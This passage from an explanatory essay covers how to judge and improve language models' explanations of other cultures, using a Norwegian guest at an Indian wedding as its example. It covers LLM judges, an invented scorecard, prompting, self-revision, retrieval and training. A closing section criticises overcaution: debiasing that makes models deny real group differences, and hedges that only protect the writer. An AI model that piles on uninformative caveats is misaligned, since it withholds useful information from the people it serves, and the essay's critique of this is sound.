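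A grader should ask for several figures before relying on a judge, because a single one can hide a serious problem. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on 1,238 answers. On two measures, they gave the same score about 60 percent of the time, but the annotator had given almost every answer a zero, the judge's averages were about ten times as high, and kappa was only about 0.1. On another measure, the judge ranked the answers much as the annotator did (a correlation of 0.88), but its average score was twice the annotator's.

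The validation should therefore report, for each label, agreement corrected for chance, the average difference in scores, and the share of faults identified by members that the judge also finds. A judge can be reliable on one label and poor on another, as FRANZ was. The validation should also report whose judgments the judge matches. *Jury Duty* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with groups of people from different cultures, and found that neither giving the judge a cultural role nor showing it examples removed the differences.

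Wan and colleagues tried seven models as judges of stance before choosing o4-mini. Two of the others scored −0.16 and 0.09 for agreement with people. Choosing the best of seven on one set of labels makes the winner look slightly better than it is, so the final check needs answers that weren't used to choose it.

The judge's instructions matter too. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o chose which of two texts was more "faithful", a term defined as nuanced, accurate and respectful. If one text is accurate but blunt and the other is courteous but wrong, we can't tell from the choice which quality decided it. Judges should be asked about each quality separately.

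### A scorecard for two answers

Suppose a grader has two answers to the Norwegian's question. The answers and all the figures below are invented. Answer A is gracious:

> An Indian wedding joins two families as well as two people. The groom arrives on horseback with a band, and the couple walk around a fire, which is a witness to their promises. Your hosts will welcome you like a relative, feed you more than you can eat, and be honoured that you have come so far.

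Answer B is plainer:

> At Hindu weddings in Delhi, about half the grooms arrive on a horse and most of the others by car. The couple walk around a fire, which many Hindus regard as a witness. Guests often talk or eat during this ritual, and dinner may be late. A Muslim wedding centres on a contract. Some couples want a smaller event than their parents do, and the families sometimes argue about who pays.

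Twenty Indians from different regions, religions and generations judge both:

| Members who | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a factual error | 3 | 2 |
| Had been to a wedding like this | 15 | 16 |
| Named something important that was missing | 13 | 6 |
| Would want a stranger to read it | 18 | 11 |
| Preferred it to the other answer | 14 | 6 |

Three groups of 100 Norwegians then take the before-and-after test. For simplicity, all three start with the same averages:

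| Norwegians' average | Measured value | Before | After A | After B | After unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooms on horseback, out of 100 | 50 | 60 | 85 | 52 | 60 |
| Perceived sameness of arrivals | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Error over ten questions, in points | | 24 | 27 | 13 | 23 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

Members prefer answer A by 14 to 6, but it leaves outsiders worse informed. Outsiders' error rises by 3 points after reading answer A and falls by 1 point after reading the unrelated text, so the effect of answer A is −4. They also become much more confident. Answer B reduces their error by 11 points, an effect of 10 after subtracting the same 1 point.

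A single total would hide this conflict. A developer who trained a model on the members' preferences would get more answers like A. The members' reasons are more useful than their vote. Of the nine who didn't want a stranger to read answer B, seven objected to the remark about who pays, though six of those seven said it was true. Eight of the ten members under 40 were happy for a stranger to read B, compared with three of the ten older members.

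The grader can remove the remark about money and retest answer B with new readers. If their error still falls to about 13 points, the remark wasn't helping the guests on these questions, and leaving it out will satisfy most of the members who objected.

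## Changing how the model answers

Deleting one remark may fix answer B, but nobody can edit every reply a chatbot gives. Users can reword their questions for free. Developers can make a model revise its drafts, give it local sources or train it further, generally in order of increasing cost.

### Wording the question

The Norwegian could ask: "I'm going to a colleague's wedding in Chennai in May. The family are Tamil Hindus. What will happen, what should I wear, and what might the couple and their parents disagree about?" This question includes a region, a period and a purpose, and asks where people within the culture might disagree. Such details probably help more than a general request for variety, which had little effect in most of the states that Seth and colleagues studied. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a question like this improves a model's explanation of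 a culture.

Most research on wording concerns prompts that make a model speak as a member of a group. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions for 15 American groups defined by race and gender. Some prompts identified the group with a label such as "a Hispanic woman", and others used a surname, as in "Ms. Garcia". The team also varied the format, and one version conveyed the identity through a short interview. Surnames and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Gemma 3 27B wrote 69.5 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when a label identified the person as Hispanic, but it never did so with a surname or an interview.

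A model may use fewer marked words after "Ms. Garcia" simply because her background affects its answer less. That is fine for a self-description, but an account of an Indian wedding has to be about India. On survey questions, the interview format brought the best model's answers slightly closer to those of real Americans when the prompt used labels, and surnames brought no improvement. Names can also lead to errors, as when the models mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones and sometimes placed people with those names in Paris. A Norwegian who mentions the colleague's surname should therefore also state the family's region and religion, if they know them.

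Naming a country in the prompt usually moves a model's stated values towards that country's, but not always. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tried this with eight models and six countries. Seven models came closer to the survey results overall, but the total distance from Iran's results grew by 3.5 percent. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that such prompts reduced the distance by 18.7 percent in English but only 4.9 percent in Chinese. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), software searched for better wordings, which improved the average further but still failed for some countries.

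A more elaborate prompt borrows from anthropology. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to reason like a fieldworker before answering survey questions as a particular Egyptian. The prompt asked it to consider insiders' and outsiders' perspectives, social class, personal experience, time and place. Exact matches with the real respondents' answers rose from 24.4 percent with an ordinary prompt to 28.4 percent, even though the ordinary prompt used a majority vote over five attempts and the anthropological prompt had only one attempt.

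Later tests of anthropological prompting were less favourable. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) tried it on three small models and five countries. All three models matched individual respondents less often than they did with a plain description of the person, and Mistral 7B fell from 32.7 to 22.6 percent. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it on CulturalBench questions with a small Qwen model, whose score fell for four of the five countries. For Turkey, it fell from 47.8 to 27.8. The same prompt helped a small Llama model detect offensive language in Arabic and Turkish. The results are therefore inconsistent, and none of these tests required a model to explain anything.

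### Making the model revise its draft

Developers can have a model check its own answer before the user sees it. Wan and colleagues tried four versions of this on their interview scripts:

1. **Fixed guidelines.** GPT-4o wrote ten rules, each with an example, and the team added them to the prompt. One rule tells the interviewer to ask whether a tradition belongs to certain regions or older generations, and to avoid "So all people from this culture do this?"
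2. **Self-revision.** The model writes a script, looks for fairness problems in it and rewrites it.
3. **A critic with a reviser.** One copy of the model writes the script, a second criticizes it against the rules, and a third rewrites it using the criticism.
4. **A planning loop.** A reviewing model decides whether the script needs more work. If so, it states the problems, lists the changes and rewrites the whole script, up to three times.

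Averaged over five models, self-revision cut the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by about 61 percent, the critic with a reviser by about 63 percent, and the guidelines alone by about 52 percent. The planning loop cut it by 78 percent, but Wan and colleagues report that result only for GPT-4o. With about 50 scripts per country, the difference between 61 and 63 percent is negligible, so self-revision is a better choice than the critic with a reviser because it is simpler.

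The percentages of GPT-4o's scripts with an outsider's stance show how the gap closed:

| Remedy | United States | India | Mean of the nine other countries | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 40.9% | 60.6% | 60.6 |
| Fixed guidelines | 48.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 36.9 |
| Self-revision | 71.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 12.7 |
| Critic with reviser | 65.9% | 91.3% | 87.4% | 21.5 |
| Planning loop | 80.4% | 89.1% | 92.9% | 12.5 |

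(Wan and colleagues give the original gap as 56.3 points, which doesn't match their own figures for the ten countries. The correction would make the remedies look slightly better.)

Every remedy made the other countries sound more foreign. The gap shrank because the American scripts changed even more. Its maximum possible size also fell, since the gap can't exceed 20 points once 80 percent of the American scripts take an outsider's stance.

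In one worked example, a reporter played by GPT-4o asks an American writer about Thanksgiving as if everyone knew the holiday. The reviewer in the planning loop lists "insufficient outsider positioning" among the faults, and after two rewrites the reporter asks how to explain Thanksgiving to someone who has never heard of it. That question would suit a Norwegian reader but puzzle an American one. An equal stance is a reasonable target when all the readers are outsiders, but applying it everywhere would make the model explain people's own holidays to them.

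Some of the revisions are improvements regardless of stance. In a script about Obon, a Japanese festival honouring the dead, the critic had the reporter ask whether all regions celebrate it and how it has changed. The critic also replaced "your culture" with "your community". These changes address flattening and would also help with weddings.

Wan and colleagues' judge labelled only the interviewer's stance, so they didn't measure whether the revised scripts were more accurate. The model invents the Japanese interviewee, so when the reporter asks about regional differences, the model has to answer from the same knowledge as before. Revision can therefore produce a more careful question followed by a made-up reply. A grader should have members of the portrayed culture check every factual claim that a revision adds, and should count the true claims that it removes.

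### Giving the model local sources

Revision can't supply facts the model lacks. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) argues that facts about regions such as Latin America appear too rarely in training text for models to memorize them reliably. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

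In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval from a purpose-built collection of cultural texts with retrieval from a web search. Web search raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash on BLEnD and NormAd. On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, the model's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 74.2 percent. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. The purpose-built collection helped less consistently because it had too many gaps, and a quarter of the entries in one of its sources concerned the United States.

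As a side effect, search increased stereotyping in another test, which gave the model a stereotyped trait and four nationalities and counted only "unsure" as correct. With search, Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often, apparently because it took stereotypes repeated on web pages as evidence. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) suggests that stereotyped documents can also increase bias on subjects they don't cover. Stereotyped documents about other subjects raised a small Qwen model's bias score on ambiguous questions about physical appearance from 10.8 to 23.5, but its score on sexual orientation didn't change.

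Better quiz scores also didn't lead to better writing. Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories set in their own country, and neither kind of retrieval made the stories seem significantly more culturally informed. Some retrieved text added specific dishes and games, but with search, Gemini sometimes summarized its sources instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. The Norwegian wants something closer to a summary, so retrieval may help explanations more than these ratings suggest.

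Retrieved text must also fit the question. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage, the share of answers with at least one claim that matches a reference norm. On questions from CultureBank, a collection of customs drawn from online communities, a small Qwen model alone scored 81.3 percent. Giving it the three closest statements from a list of norms cut this to between 45 and 50 percent. The list came from only 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions, so the closest statements were probably often about something else.

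For Indian weddings, a developer should choose records of particular events, such as a family's invitation, over travel articles about Indian weddings in general. Searching in Tamil or Hindi would also find pages written for members of the culture.

### Training on cultural data

*NORMCRAFT* also describes training a separate model to list the norms that apply to a situation, which a second model then used in its answer. On SafeWorld, a set of questions about cultural and legal norms, coverage rose from 52.4 to 76.8 percent. The same norm-listing model reached 72.7 percent before training, so most of the gain came without it. In a smaller sample checked by people, the untrained model with three worked examples scored 75 percent and the trained one scored 73 percent. A developer could therefore start by having a model list the relevant norms before it answers, and train a norm-listing model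 only if that isn't enough.

Liu and colleagues, who retested anthropological prompting, also trained seven small models on simulated conversations between members of a culture. After training, six of them matched individual survey answers more often, and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.6 to 39.7 percent. Training Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about cultural facts, such as facts about Kung Pao chicken, made almost no difference.

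A larger Llama model wrote those conversations, rather than people from the cultures they portray. Its instructions described China as "highly hierarchical" and Germany as "highly individualistic". In one conversation, a Chinese security guard offers to walk an older tourist to the toilet, and the offer is labeled as an example of the respect "customary in Chinese culture". Training on such labels could teach a model to essentialize even as its survey scores improve. When the team asked people from the five countries to review a few conversations, some reviewers gave opposite verdicts on the same conversation.

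Training for one culture can make a model worse at another. In the study that introduced anthropological prompting, further training on Arabic and English text raised a Llama 2 model's match with Egyptian answers in Arabic from 44.7 to 49.5 out of 100, but lowered its match with American answers in English from 63.9 to 54.6. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* avoids this interference by training a separate add-on for each culture on examples that GPT-4o wrote from web searches. The model then selects which add-on to use. This raised the score for China on CulturalBench from 36.1 to 53.4. The paper's evidence for interference is mixed, though, because one of its two comparison methods often did better when trained on all the cultures together.

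Training data from real members of a culture is rarer. *PLURAL* (2026) includes a comparison model trained on the Community Alignment dataset, but the paper is about matching national values, not explaining a culture. A developer who used such data to train a model to explain a culture would also face the problem in the scorecard, where members preferred the gracious answer that left outsiders worse informed. Members' corrections of specific sentences would be safer to train on than their overall preferences.

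### Caveats that inform

All these remedies can make a model more cautious. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks rewarded models for treating all groups alike. Telling a model to remove bias can make it deny real differences. For instance, it might say that American law treats a shop's ban on headwear the same way for a baseball cap and a hijab, even though the law protects religious dress.

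Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, split the task in two. The model first decides whether a difference between groups matters in the situation, and only then answers. Across ten models and four tests, this gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations, and it nearly always beat asking the model to remove bias. The score counts only questions where a difference does matter:

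difference awareness = correct answers where a difference matters / all questions where one matters

A model that sees differences everywhere could do very well on this, so a second measure is needed:

contextual awareness = correct answers where a difference matters / (those answers + differences asserted where none matters)

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions where a difference matters, but wrongly asserts a difference on 600 of 1,000 questions where none matters. It scores 90 percent on the first measure and 60 percent on the second. The four tests concern judgments such as which assumption is more harmful, mostly about groups in the United States, so their use for explaining cultures is untested.

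The two steps are still a sensible way to decide where a caveat belongs. Religion changes what a couple does during the ceremony, so the sentence about the ceremony needs the word "Hindu". Guests at a wedding of any religion will probably be fed, so a sentence about the meal needs no qualification.

Some qualifications add information and others only protect the writer. Compare these:

> Some Indian weddings may include a fire, although customs can vary and not everyone does this.

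> At most Hindu weddings the couple walk around a fire, while a Muslim wedding centres on a contract.

The sentences are about equally long, but a reader of the first can't tell whether to expect a fire at two weddings in 100 or at 98. Under Mohanty's substitution test, it becomes "Some Norwegian weddings may include a fire," which is just as true, so a reader learns almost nothing about India from the original. A grader can run this test on every hedged sentence and either delete the hedge or replace it with a place, a group or a rough frequency. Doubts about the whole answer, such as doubts about its sources, need stating only once.

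### The poor draft, rewritten

India's marriage laws show how much weddings vary. Under the Hindu Marriage Act of 1955, a couple may follow the customs of either family. If those include taking seven steps before a fire, the marriage becomes binding at the seventh. A 1967 amendment for what is now Tamil Nadu also recognizes Hindu weddings without a priest, in which the couple may exchange garlands or rings, or tie a *thaali*, in front of friends and relatives. These "self-respect" marriages grew out of a movement against caste and priestly authority. The Special Marriage Act of 1954 lets couples of different religions, or none, marry before an official after 30 days' notice.

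Weddings also vary by class. Wealthy families may hire a hotel for several days, while the state of Uttar Pradesh pays for group weddings of couples from poor families. Claims about differences between generations need more care, because love marriages are not new and models often misjudge how norms have changed. The rewritten answer therefore reports disagreement between couples and their parents without claiming a trend.

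| Poor draft | Replacement | Fault repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Indians are a warm and deeply traditional people who put family above everything else" | Parents often have a large say, and some couples choose each other | Essentializing |
| "a dazzling riot of colour" | Bright clothes are welcome | Exoticizing: a visitor's reaction becomes advice |
| "ancient chants rise through clouds of incense" | A priest recites Sanskrit verses, often into a microphone | Exoticizing |
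| "the groom arrives on horseback like a prince" | He may come on a horse or in a car | Exoticizing and flattening |
| "The celebrations last for days" | Two or three days for well-off families, one day for others | Flattening by class, while keeping a real difference |
| "the couple circle the sacred fire" | Most Hindu couples in northern cities do, and many regard the fire as a witness | Flattening, and a missing reason |
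| Nothing on other ceremonies | Tamil, Muslim, Sikh and Christian weddings | Omission |
| Nothing on being a guest | Food, photographs, clothes and presents | Omission |
| Nothing on sources | The model's knowledge leans towards big city weddings | An unstated viewpoint |

The full answer reads:

> Weddings differ by religion, region and budget, so it's worth asking your colleague which events the invitation covers. At most Hindu weddings in northern cities, the couple walk around a fire, which many Hindus regard as a witness to the marriage. A priest recites Sanskrit verses, often into a microphone. The groom may arrive on a horse or in a car, usually behind a band. In Tamil Nadu the main moment is usually the tying of a pendant, and some couples there marry without a priest. A Muslim wedding centres on a contract, Sikh couples walk around their scripture, and Christians usually marry in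 church. Well-off families may hold several events over two or three days, with hundreds of guests. Others fit everything into one day, in a hall or a tent near the house. Parents often have a large say in the match and the guest list, but some couples choose each other, and some want only a registry office, which their parents may resist. As a guest you'll mostly eat, talk and queue for a photograph with the couple, and dinner may be late. Bright clothes are welcome, but it's best to check before wearing white, which many Hindus associate with mourning. In a Sikh temple, you'll need to cover your head and take off your shoes. Cash in an envelope is a common present. Most of what I know comes from accounts of big city weddings, so your colleague is a better guide than I am.

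This leaves the model about 65 of the 300 words. A guest who has already named the city and the family's religion would get more from a fuller account of that family's ceremony than from a description of Jain or Buddhist weddings.
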